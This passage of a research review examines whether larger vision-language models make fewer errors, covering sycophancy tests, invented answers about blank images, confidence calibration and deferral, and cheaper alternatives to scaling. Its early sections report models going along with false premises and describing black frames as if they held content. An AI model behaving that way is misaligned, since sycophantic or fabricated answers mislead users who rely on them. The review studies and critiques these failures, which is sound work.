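Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, predicted that larger models would be more sycophantic but less trusting of the question. To test this, they built AIpsych, a set of 40,000 questions about 2,000 photographs. Each group of four prompts concerns one object:

1. The first prompt describes the object with a mixture of its real colour and a false one, and offers only flawed options. A model should choose none of them.
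2. The second repeats the question and asks whether it contains a mistake.
3. The third does the same but adds "Don't be sycophantic".
4. The fourth repeats the original question with the extra option "else".

If a model picks a flawed option at the first prompt, its answers to the next two determine its label. If it denies any mistake both times, the label is "authority bias", because the model supposedly trusts the question. If it denies a mistake and then admits one when told not to be sycophantic, the label is Type I sycophancy. If it admits a mistake both times, the label is Type II, which Liu and colleagues consider a weaker sign of sycophancy. Admitting a mistake and then denying it is a logical inconsistency, which the table leaves out.

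| Model | Picks a flawed option | Authority bias | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.5% | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.9% | 38.2% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.6% | 40.1% | 13.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.9% | 16.4% | 5.0% | 53.4% |
| Ovis2-2B | 88.5% | 82.5% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 99.5% | 35.7% | 14.2% | 42.3% |
| Ovis2-34B | 91.8% | 16.5% | 17.3% | 58.0% |
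| InternVL3-1B | 96.2% | 41.0% | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 99.1% | 33.7% | 38.9% | 18.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 96.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 17.0% |

Larger Qwen2.5-VL and Ovis2 models generally invent less and resist misleading questions better, but InternVL3 shows no clear trend. In LLaVA-NeXT models built on the Vicuna language model, authority bias worsens with size, rising from 38.7% at 7B to 92.6% at 34B.

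The first column matters most to users, and it changes little with model size. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model still picks a flawed option 84% of the time. Larger models more often acknowledge the mistake when asked about it, and the largest usually does. Of 120 students who answered a small sample of the questions, just under half were misled by the first prompt.

The test can't fully support its labels. Liu and colleagues didn't first ask a neutral question about the object's colour, so "authority bias" may include models that misperceived the colour. A model that changes its answer after "Don't be sycophantic" might have done so after any change to the prompt. Type II may reflect the format, since the second and third prompts offer no correct option.

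The fourth prompt lets models reject the question by choosing "else". Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose it 20.4% of the time, the 7B model 0.1%, the 32B model 50.5% and the 72B model 43.7%. In Ovis2, the rate rose from 0.3% at 2B to 22.2% at 34B. With this option, the largest model in each family rejected bad questions more often than the smallest, but much less often than the students, who chose "else" 81.3% of the time.

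### Questions about a missing picture

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) used a more obvious false premise. They asked models 1,000 ordinary questions about photographs, then replaced each photograph with a black frame, random noise or an unrelated picture. A model that describes something in a black frame must be inventing its answer, though some questions have a likely answer even without an image.

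For the black frames, they inferred what had gone wrong in three steps:

1. They measured the probability of sentences such as "The image is completely black", first with the photograph and then with the black frame. If the probability of one of them rose by a factor of about 4.5 or more per token, they concluded that the model had registered the missing image.
2. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved when the photograph disappeared. If they moved very little, the model was using a language shortcut, answering from the question without much help from the image.
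3. If the probabilities did move, another language model judged whether the reply refused or gave an answer. Hong and Quan call an answer at this point "visual sycophancy".

The last column below counts every invented answer about a black frame, including those from language shortcuts.

| Model | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Refusal | All invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% | 45.8% |
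| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 21.2% | 34.3% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 34.7% | 48.0% | 16.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |

Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation invent answers more often. That is true of Llama, but in Qwen2.5-VL the share of invented answers fell from 45.8% to 40.4%. Visual sycophancy rose in Qwen2.5-VL partly because the larger model passed the first two steps far more often. Among the cases that passed both steps, the share with an invented answer rose only from 35% to 42%, compared with a rise from 44% to 74% in Llama.

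The larger Qwen2.5-VL model also did much better with random noise, inventing answers 9.4% of the time compared with 67.9% for the 7B model. When given an unrelated picture, it described the picture as containing objects mentioned only in the question 9.7% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the 7B model. Testing with only a black frame therefore makes this family look worse than it is.

The evidence also does not fully justify the word "sycophancy". Hong and Quan point out that no user pressured the models. A rise in the probability of "The image is completely black" shows that the black frame affected the model, but not that the model knew its answer was false. The same is true of the linear probes that distinguished black frames from photographs almost perfectly in every model. The practical problem remains, since 20 of 25 sycophantic replies in a small human check gave no sign that anything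 was wrong with the image.

Earlier versions of the paper counted many explicit refusals as sycophancy and reported much higher rates, which Hong and Quan have withdrawn. Even in the corrected comparison, they ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-90B at 4-bit precision and the smaller models at 16-bit, so compression could explain part of the difference between sizes.

Qwen3-VL refused to answer questions about a black frame in at least 92% of cases at both sizes. Its 8B model invented answers far less often than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has about nine times as many parameters. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the final stages of training taught the newer models to refuse, but they could not separate the effect of this change from other differences between the generations.

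## Do larger models know better when they are wrong?

When Qwen3-VL refuses to describe a black frame, the user can see that something is wrong. Most wrong answers come without a refusal, so a system built on a VLM needs another warning. One option is deferral, in which the system attaches a confidence to each answer and passes the least confident ones to a person. Larger models made deferral safer in a small test on food photographs, but on medical images they are about as overconfident as small ones.

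### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. It discriminates well if its wrong answers get lower confidence than its right ones. A model can be calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa, as three invented models show. Each answers 90 of 100 questions correctly.

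| Model | Confidence | Calibrated? | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every answer | yes | 0.50 |
| B | 100% on 80 answers, all right; 50% on 20 answers, half of them right | yes | 0.94 |
| C | 100% on the same 80 answers; 95% on the other 20 | no | 0.94 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to defer to a reviewer, because it is the same for every answer. With model B or C, a reviewer can find all 10 errors by checking 20 answers. Model C's 95% is badly wrong as a probability, but its confidence scores still rank the answers usefully.

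The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simplest measure of calibration is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. This gap is zero for A and B and 9 points for C. Researchers also use the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

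Real models can come close to model A. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, prompted a Qwen2-VL model with 2 billion parameters to state its confidence in each answer. It nearly always gave a confidence of around 90%, and it was right about 90% of the time. Its calibration error was only 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance.

### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers get a confidence from a VLM in three main ways:

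- **Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. It is cheap and works with any model, but the model may only be imitating the numbers that people usually write.
- **Sampled confidence** measures agreement. Researchers ask the same question many times with some randomness in the output. If 15 of 20 answers are "pneumonia", the confidence is 75%.
- **Internal confidence** comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. If the answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, their mean is 0.8. This requires access to the probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

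A model's hidden vectors can contain more information about its errors than its text does. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the vectors of three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On POPE, a yes/no test of whether an object is present, the probes predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC above 0.95 for two of the three models. How sharply a model's attention focused on one part of the image was almost useless for predicting whether its answer was right. Each model came from a different family, so the study can't show whether size matters.

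### Overconfidence on medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models of different sizes, giving eight models 2,012 questions about medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. A third were yes/no questions and the rest were open, such as which organ looks abnormal. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and used a small language model to group answers with the same meaning and to grade the open answers.

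| Model | Error rate | Mean sampled confidence | Overconfidence gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 43.8% | 86.0% | 0.298 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.5% | 94.3% | 0.338 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.9% | 95.4% | 0.304 | 0.601 |
| InternVL3-2B | 44.6% | 77.4% | 0.220 | 0.752 |
| InternVL3-8B | 38.2% | 81.1% | 0.192 | 0.730 |
| InternVL3-38B | 45.1% | 76.7% | 0.218 | 0.714 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 56.6% | 64.0% | 0.206 | 0.670 |
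| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 52.8% | 75.1% | 0.279 | 0.632 |

From 2B to 32B, Qwen3-VL's accuracy and confidence both rise by about nine points, so confidence still exceeds accuracy by about 30 points. The 32B model's confidence implies about 5 errors in 100 answers, but it makes 35.

InternVL3-38B makes more errors than the 8B model. About three-quarters of the additional errors are on open questions in one of the three datasets, VQA-Med-2019, where accuracy falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. Marking errors could explain some of this drop. In a check of 125 answers that included many disputed ones, the marking model rejected about a quarter of the answers that a human expert accepted. If the 38B model words its answers less like the reference answers than the 8B model does, more of its correct answers would be marked wrong.

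Byun and colleagues made 15 comparisons between models of neighbouring sizes, covering yes/no questions, open questions and both together. Calibration improved with size in 8 comparisons and worsened in 7. Without the combined results, which repeat the other two, it improved in 6 and worsened in 4. Neither count shows a consistent benefit from size.

The AUROC column is worse for deferral, because AUROC falls with each increase in model size. This is probably because larger models repeat the same answer more often, including when it is wrong. On the 355 yes/no questions in the SLAKE dataset, Qwen3-VL-32B gave practically the same answer to each question all 20 times. Its mean confidence was 100.0%, but its accuracy was 80.3%. Since every answer had the same confidence, the AUROC was 0.5.

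Stated confidence points the other way. These are the AUROC values for the open questions:

| Model | Sampled | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.695 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.643 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.641 | 0.702 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.782 | 0.543 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.764 | 0.614 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.740 | 0.656 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.706 | 0.603 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.645 | 0.613 |

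In each family, the largest model's stated confidence distinguishes errors from correct answers better than the smallest model's, including on yes/no questions. Its calibration error is also lower in five of the six combinations of family and question type. The evidence that scaling does not fix overconfidence therefore comes mainly from sampled confidence, although stated confidence is still far too high at every size.

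Even the decline in sampled confidence depends on the prompt. When the Qwen3-VL models reasoned step by step before answering the open questions, their AUROC rose with size, from 0.734 at 2B to 0.766 at 8B and 0.771 at 32B. The InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT models did not improve with size in this way.

### Deferral on damaged photographs

Ferdous found a much larger benefit from size. The test used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names for the dish. Each photograph appeared clean and in 18 damaged versions, covering six kinds of damage (compression, motion blur, darkness, glare, rotation and loss of resolution) at three strengths each. The models were the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, both compressed to 4 bits.

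| Average over the 19 conditions | 2B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| AUROC, internal confidence | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The larger model's token probabilities separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly, but its stated confidence is still at or near chance in 8 of the 19 conditions. The small model gave a readable confidence number only 64% of the time, so its stated-confidence result covers fewer answers than that of the 7B model, which always gave one.

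A working system has to choose its deferral threshold before it knows how good the images will be. Ferdous therefore set each model's threshold on the clean photographs, so that it answered 90 of the 100 questions and deferred the 10 with the lowest internal confidence. The same threshold then applied to the damaged versions. The table shows what happened to each 100 questions:

| Model and images | Answered | Of those, wrong | Deferred |
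|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, clean | 90 | 2 | 10 |
| 2B, darkest | 48 | 6 | 52 |
| 2B, strongest glare | 65 | 12 | 35 |
| 7B, clean | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 7B, darkest | 39 | 0 | 61 |
| 7B, strongest glare | 44 | 0 | 56 |

In the darkest condition, the 7B model would get about 20 questions wrong if it had to answer all of them. All of these errors fell below the threshold, so a person would have checked them, along with about 41 correct answers. The 2B model would get about 41 questions wrong, of which 35 fell below the threshold and 6 did not.

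So the larger model avoids errors on bad images by deferring more often, as it should. But 39 answers is a small sample, and finding no errors in it is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how confidence is measured. Twenty samples are too few to distinguish fairly high confidence from very high confidence. If a model gives an answer 97% of the time, all 20 samples will agree in 54% of cases. At 99.9%, they will agree in 98% of cases. Both answers will therefore often get a sampled confidence of 100%, even though their token probabilities differ. Larger models that rarely vary their answers would lose the most information.

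Byun and colleagues have some evidence for this. On yes/no questions, they added a second signal to the sampled confidence, based on the difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". For Qwen3-VL-8B, adding this signal gave an AUROC 0.15 higher than adding one based on further samples. The two studies roughly agree on stated confidence. Both found that larger models do somewhat better but still do poorly.

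The tasks also produce different errors. Darkness or glare can obscure a dish so that several names seem equally likely, which spreads the token probabilities across them. A model that lacks medical knowledge or consistently misreads a scan may give the same wrong answer every time with no sign of doubt. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

Ferdous also has much less data on errors. The 7B model gave only about 124 wrong answers in total. Outside the darkest condition, it gave about six per condition, and an AUROC based on six errors can be close to 1 by chance. In the darkest condition, it made about 20 errors, and its internal AUROC was at its lowest, 0.89, with a 95% interval reaching down to 0.80. The comparison also stops at 7 billion parameters, while Byun and colleagues went up to 38 billion.

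Compression may also exaggerate the effect of size. The uncompressed 2B model had an internal AUROC of 0.95, close to the compressed 7B model's 0.98.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), which Ferdous dated one day earlier, gives another reason for caution. It tested the same uncompressed 2B model on the same kinds of damage. In the darkest condition the model got 22% right, compared with 60% in the later paper, and its internal AUROC was 0.62, with an interval that includes chance. The cause of the 38-point difference in accuracy is unclear, and because the two tests were so similar, their results are a weak basis for a general claim about dark images.

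### Confident errors that a threshold can miss

High internal AUROC on food photographs does not carry over to every task. In the comparison described earlier, Erol also recorded token probabilities for the 2,000 VQAv2 questions. The compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mean confidence of 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. The 500-million-parameter model's confidence varied much more, and its calibration error was about half as large (0.228 against 0.443).

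Erol concludes that the 7B model's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to accept, but the calibration results alone don't establish that. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a model could in principle give all its right answers 0.9999 and all its wrong ones 0.998 and still separate them perfectly. Using those scores would require a threshold within that narrow range, which might not work on other images. Erol also notes that very short answers tend to push token probabilities towards 1. As before, comparing these two models can't isolate the effect of size.

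Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked for confident errors in which a model makes little use of the image. The test resembles Hong and Quan's with black frames, but it blurs only the part of the image that the question is about. Across six models and three perception benchmarks, blurring barely changed the next-token probabilities on 40% to 97% of questions. Some wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.99.

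Qwen2.5-VL-32B was no less prone to ignoring the image than the 7B version. However, among the answers that depended least on the image, the 32B model had the smallest share of confident errors of all six models. Token confidence was also the best way to detect its errors on all three perception benchmarks. So a larger model can ignore the image just as often as a smaller one, yet its confidence can be more useful for detecting errors. With only one pair of sizes from the same family, it is hard to say whether size is the reason.

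### What recalibration can fix

Developers can correct overconfidence after training. A common method, Platt scaling, takes the original confidence *c* and calculates

new confidence = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*ac* + *b*)).

Developers fit *a* and *b* to a set of answers they have already marked as right or wrong. Byun and colleagues did this for the stated confidence of the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, the calibration error fell from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes/no questions. Recalibration also worked about equally well on the sampled confidence of all three Qwen3-VL sizes, so a buyer with some marked answers has little reason to choose a larger model for its calibration.

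Recalibration can't improve discrimination, because it keeps the answers in the same order. If two answers start at 95% and 90% confidence, they might end at 65% and 55%, but the first will still rank above the second. Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC on open questions was 0.710 both before and after Platt scaling. If a model gave every answer the same 99.9% confidence, recalibration could only change them all to another shared number, say 55.6%, which would be accurate on average but wouldn't help anyone find the errors.

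The correction can also fail when the images change. In his earlier study, Ferdous fitted a similar method, temperature scaling, to clean photographs. The 2B model was right on 99% of these photographs, but its stated confidence was about 90%, so the method raised its confidence. This nearly eliminated the calibration error on clean images. In the darkest condition, where accuracy was 22%, the same adjustment increased the calibration error from 0.650 to 0.756.

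Changing how the answers rank by confidence requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score, which compares ten answers about the original image with ten about a slightly altered copy. This raised AUROC by an average of 0.053 across the eight models. For Qwen3-VL-32B on open questions, the AUROC of sampled confidence rose from 0.641 to 0.753, but this required generating 20 more answers per question.

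Developers can also train a model to state better confidences. *VL-Calibration* (2026) does this for Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which learn to give separate scores for what they saw and how they reasoned. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested the results on ten benchmarks, most of them about mathematics:

| Stated confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
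|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 0.537 | 0.432 |
| 8B, ordinary | 0.561 | 0.402 |
| 4B, after calibration training | 0.764 | 0.116 |
| 8B, after calibration training | 0.768 | 0.081 |

Doubling the model's size raised the AUROC by 0.024, while the training raised it by more than 0.2 at both sizes. Even the small gain from size is doubtful, because elsewhere in the same paper the ordinary 8B model averages 0.664 over ten benchmarks, which differs from its score here by four times that gain.

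The trained models may get better numbers without checking their own work. Yang and colleagues hid a model's written reasoning from it just before it stated its confidence. If the confidence came from reviewing that reasoning, hiding it should have a clear effect. Confidence fell in the ordinary models, by 0.04 at 4B and 0.08 at 8B, but rose slightly in the trained models. The trained models may have learned which kinds of question they usually get right. That would help a system defer difficult kinds of question, but not catch a mistake on an easy one. *VL-Calibration* found that visual hallucination was the most common cause of the wrong answers to which the trained models still gave fairly high confidence.

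## When does something other than a larger model reduce errors more?

As with badly stated confidence, users can often reduce wrong answers more cheaply than by switching to a larger model. They can use a newer model of the same size, send sharper images, let the model reason for longer, divide the work between two models, or store a model at lower precision so that more parameters fit in memory.

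### A newer model of the same size

The table gives Alibaba's published scores for three generations of its Qwen models on MMStar and MMBench, two general tests of perception and reasoning. The scores for the two older generations come from the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), and those for the newest come from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*.

| Model | MMStar | MMBench (English) |
|---|---|---|
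| Qwen2-VL-72B | 68.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.9 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, with reasoning | 68.1 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 75.3 | 85.3 |

On MMStar, the newest 2B model practically ties with a 72B model released little more than a year earlier, and the newest 8B model beats both older 72B models. On MMBench, the older 72B models still lead. The Qwen3-VL models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer, which accounts for some of their gain but probably not all of it. On BLINK's visual tasks, the Qwen3-VL-8B version that answers directly still scored 69.1 in Alibaba's tests, compared with 64.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

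A new generation can also score lower on some benchmarks. From Qwen2-VL-72B to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the score on the mathematics test MATH-Vision rose from 25.9 to 38.1, but HallusionBench fell from 58.1 to 55.2, and RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, fell from 77.8 to 75.7. The newer 7B model nearly matched the older 72B in mathematics (25.1) but trailed it by nine points on RealWorldQA (68.5). For some errors, a new generation can help much less than a larger model. From InternVL2.5 to InternVL3, HallusionBench scores rose by about two points at both 1B and 78B, while going from 1B to 78B within either generation added about 18.

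Scores from different reports are not strictly comparable. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 54.9 on MMStar, nine points below Alibaba's own figure for the same model. That difference is larger than the gap between Alibaba's 7B and 72B scores. Benchmark questions have also had more time to get into the training data of newer models.

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving several generations the same test. On one of its measures, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.061 and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 0.243, about four times as high at the same size. The next generation did not improve on this, with Qwen3.5-2B scoring 0.237. Size still mattered a good deal. Qwen3-VL scored 0.374 at 4B and 0.446 at 8B. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.415, slightly below the older 8B model.

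Some of the gains in small models also depend on larger ones. Alibaba trains its small Qwen3-VL models, including the 2B, by distillation, in which a strong "teacher" model, here a much larger one, trains a weaker "student". The student first learns from answers that the teacher wrote. It then writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Alibaba uses only text for this step but reports that reasoning about images also improves.

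Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan's claim fits the Qwen results, but it isn't evidence about VLMs in particular. It also compares better methods with more training computation, which isn't the same as more parameters.

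### More visual tokens

A user with a fixed amount of computation per question can spend it on a larger backbone or on more visual tokens. Zhao and colleagues worked out the best division by combining their fitted law with a cost. A backbone with *N* parameters performs about 2*N* operations for each token it reads, so

cost = 2*N*(*R* + *T*),

where *R* is the number of visual tokens and *T* the number of text tokens in the prompt. Doubling the backbone doubles the cost. Doubling the visual tokens raises it by only about 70% in their data, because the text stays the same length.

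At the best division, a little more computation would reduce error equally whether it went to the backbone or to visual tokens. If the tokens offered more, the user could shrink the backbone slightly, buy tokens with the savings and make fewer errors at the same cost. In symbols, the condition is

(α/*p*) × *A*/*N*^α = (β/*q*) × *B*/*R*^β.

*A*/*N*^α and *B*/*R*^β are the backbone and visual parts of the error. The cost exponents *p* and *q* describe how quickly cost rises with *N* and *R*. Zhao and colleagues estimate them at 1.00 and 0.77.

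As the budget grows, most of the extra computation should go to the part of the error with the *smaller* exponent. That sounds backwards, but a part with a large exponent shrinks so quickly that little of it is soon left to remove. In QwenVL, the median exponent is 0.59 for the backbone and 0.17 for visual tokens. In InternVL, it is 0.19 for the backbone and 4.66 for visual tokens. Putting these medians into the rule shows what a tenfold larger budget should buy:

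| | Backbone | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| QwenVL | 1.9 times as large | 8.8 times as many |
| InternVL | 9.3 times as large | 1.1 times as many |

In Qwen3-VL's fit on HR-Bench, doubling the backbone from 6.6 to 13.2 billion parameters removes about 1.5 points of error and doubles the compute. If the visual part of the error falls at the QwenVL median rate, doubling the visual tokens from about 1,100 in the same fit removes nearly 4 points and increases compute by 70%.

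The two families differ because of how they turn pixels into tokens. QwenVL's token count increases with image size. When Zhao and colleagues enlarged the longer edge from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the count rose 34- to 88-fold. InternVL's number of tiles depends mainly on the image's proportions, so the same enlargement left the tile count unchanged for 70% of questions.

The advice for InternVL therefore follows more from how it handles images than from a finding about what it requires. The median visual exponent of 4.66 comes from only three fits, because the rest stopped at the search limit. A sharper image still helps, because each tile then holds real detail instead of an enlarged blur, and it usually adds no computation in the backbone. It makes sense for an InternVL user to send the full-size image before considering a larger model.

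The compute formula leaves out the vision encoder, which matters most for the smallest models. Qwen3-VL-2B has an encoder of about 0.3 billion parameters that processes four patches for every visual token. By the same rule of two operations per parameter, the encoder adds more than half as much computation per visual token as the backbone. Extra visual tokens are therefore a less efficient use of computation for a 2B model than the formula implies, while for a 32B model the encoder makes little difference.

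### The cost of always taking the largest model

Real users choose from a short list of models and image sizes. Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of choosing on 2,379 simulated decisions. For each, they fitted the law without one backbone size and one image size, then used it to choose among the settings they had left out. They measured loss as the difference in error between the chosen setting and the best one within the budget.

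| Method | Average loss | Loss exceeded in one decision in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the lowest predicted error | 0.76 points | 2.74 points |
| Calculate the ideal division, take the nearest setting | 2.33 points | 7.71 points |
| Three fixed rules | 4.09 to 7.56 points | 12.23 to 20.14 points |

One fixed rule always uses the largest backbone that fits the budget, another uses the most visual tokens, and a third compromises between the two. The first rule loses at least four points on average because it leaves too little of the budget for the image. Using the most tokens regardless of the model is no more reliable.

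The best method uses the fitted law to predict the error for every available setting and picks the setting with the lowest. It needs graded answers from a range of models and image sizes, which most users don't have. The test also shows only that the law carries over to new settings on a familiar benchmark, not to a new kind of task.

### Why an earlier study advised the opposite

Li and colleagues concluded from the multiplicative law that a user should take the largest backbone and cut the visual tokens drastically. If the question never changes, as in a car that checks the road for hazards, the system can process the text once and store the result. One visual token per image was then best. With a new 50-token question each time, the best number was about 16, down from the original 576.

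Their exponents were 0.077 for the backbone and 0.015 for tokens. Suppose a user doubles the backbone and halves the tokens, which leaves the cost unchanged when the text is free. In a multiplicative law, this changes the reducible error by a factor of

2^−0.077 × 2^0.015 ≈ 0.96.

Each such swap removes another 4%, so the user should continue until one token is left. QwenVL's backbone exponent is also larger than its token exponent, yet Zhao's law leads to the opposite advice. In an additive law, a larger backbone doesn't reduce the visual part of the error, so cutting tokens eventually adds more error than enlarging the backbone removes.

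The tests differ as well. Li and colleagues used 336-pixel images and benchmarks such as AI2D and MMMU, where visual tokens look dispensable because models can answer many questions without seeing the image. But they also found that tokens mattered more than backbone size on tasks that involve reading text. Their advice suits questions about the general content of a scene, while Zhao's suits questions about small details, such as a serial number in the corner.

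Li and colleagues also trained a module to compress each image into fewer tokens, so their single token was a learned summary of the whole image. Shrinking an image until it yields only a few tokens would probably lose far more information.

### Longer reasoning

A small model can also use its computation to write out its reasoning. By the two-operations rule, an 8B model that reads a 1,000-token prompt and writes 3,000 tokens does the same amount of computation as a 32B model that reads the prompt and answers immediately. The small model will usually be slower because it writes its tokens one at a time.

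Step-by-step prompting helped many larger models recover in the reversed cases that Saxena and colleagues retested, though less often on perception. A possible reason, offered by Tian and colleagues, is that long reasoning makes a model rely less on the image. They studied three 7-billion-parameter VLMs trained to reason. To see how accuracy changed during the reasoning, they interrupted it at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer.

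Reasoning raised accuracy on all four benchmarks at first, but further reasoning added little and then began to lower it. On MMStar and HallusionBench, accuracy ended more than 2% below its peak, which cancelled most of the earlier gain.

GPT-5 sorted the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1. It classed 55% as errors of perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33% as errors of logic. In about a third of the perceptual errors, the model would have answered correctly if interrupted at some earlier point. These make up about 18% of all its errors, but that is an overestimate. A question counts as recoverable if any one of many interruptions produced the right answer, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

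The model gave less attention to the visual tokens as its reasoning grew longer. Tian and colleagues show this decline for only one example, and attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses. Inserting the image again at four points during the reasoning was a better test. It raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, which suggests that the model had been making too little use of the image.

They also trained models to keep looking at the image as they reason. At 20 points in the reasoning, the training procedure shows the model a true or false statement about the image and rewards it for judging the statement correctly, with more weight on later points. The model gets this reward only when its final answer is right, so it can't gain by cutting its reasoning short. The resulting 7B model averaged 51.1 on six mathematics and logic tests and 63.1 on four general tests, compared with 49.1 and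 59.9 for Vision-R1.

The 3B model trained in visual reasoning averaged 41.0 on the mathematics and logic tests, against 40.1 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The training therefore appears to help more than doubling the model's size, but this depends on a low score for the 7B model. Three of the tests also appear in Alibaba's report, and on all three Alibaba's scores for the 7B model are higher than those of the trained 3B model. On MathVerse, the difference is 13 points (49.2 against 35.8).

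Irrelevant objects can mislead a reasoning model without making it reason for longer. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) added one to four extra objects to photographs and geometry diagrams. They tested four reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether size helps. They had each model answer every question five times so they could compare short and long reasoning on the same question.

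Extra objects in an image lowered accuracy at every length of reasoning but barely changed how long the models reasoned. In the photographs, objects that suggested a wrong answer, such as a birdcage beside a car, did the most harm. Irrelevant sentences in the question, by contrast, made the models reason for longer and make more mistakes. A system that flags unusually long reasoning could therefore catch some errors caused by the text, but would miss those caused by clutter in the image.

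The content of the models' reasoning predicted errors better than its length did. Qwen3-VL-8B was right more than 97% of the time when fewer than a fifth of the visual features in its reasoning belonged to the added objects, and almost always wrong when more than half did. Blocking the final answer's access to the reasoning about those objects raised accuracy, so that reasoning contributed to the errors.

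Telling the models to identify the main object first and reason only from its features raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The gain was 1.8 to 4.0 points on Waterbirds, a test with photographs of land birds over water and water birds on land. These improvements are small, but changing a prompt takes almost no effort.

### Splitting the work between two small models

Endo and Yeung-Levy designed Extract+Think to fix the weak perception they had found in small backbones. It divides the work as their Prism experiment did, with a small VLM describing the image for a small text-only model.

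To train the first model, they turned ordinary training questions into description tasks. A program combines each question and its answer into a statement, then prompts a VLM to describe every visual detail relevant to that statement. The small model learns to write such descriptions, so it trains on one skill instead of many. The second model, a Qwen3 language model, needs no visual training and reasons step by step, using up to 4,096 tokens.

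The table compares the system with others on tasks from Endo and Yeung-Levy's training data and on MMStar, which was not in that data. Sizes refer to the language models.

| System | Size | Training tasks | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.7B | 76.8 | 40.9 |
| Two models, without the new training or reasoning | 1.7B + 4B | 69.4 | 39.4 |
| Extract+Think, smaller | 0.6B + 1.7B | 80.3 | 46.6 |
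| Extract+Think, larger | 1.7B + 4B | 85.3 | 52.6 |
| PrismCaptioner | 7B + 70B | 78.3 | 45.7 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.5B | 83.2 | 48.2 |

The smaller version of Extract+Think beats PrismCaptioner, an earlier two-model system with more than 30 times as many parameters. But its lead on MMStar is only 0.9 points and comes from mathematics questions. The two systems average almost the same on the other five kinds of question. PrismCaptioner also pairs its describer with an older language model, so part of Extract+Think's advantage comes from newer training.

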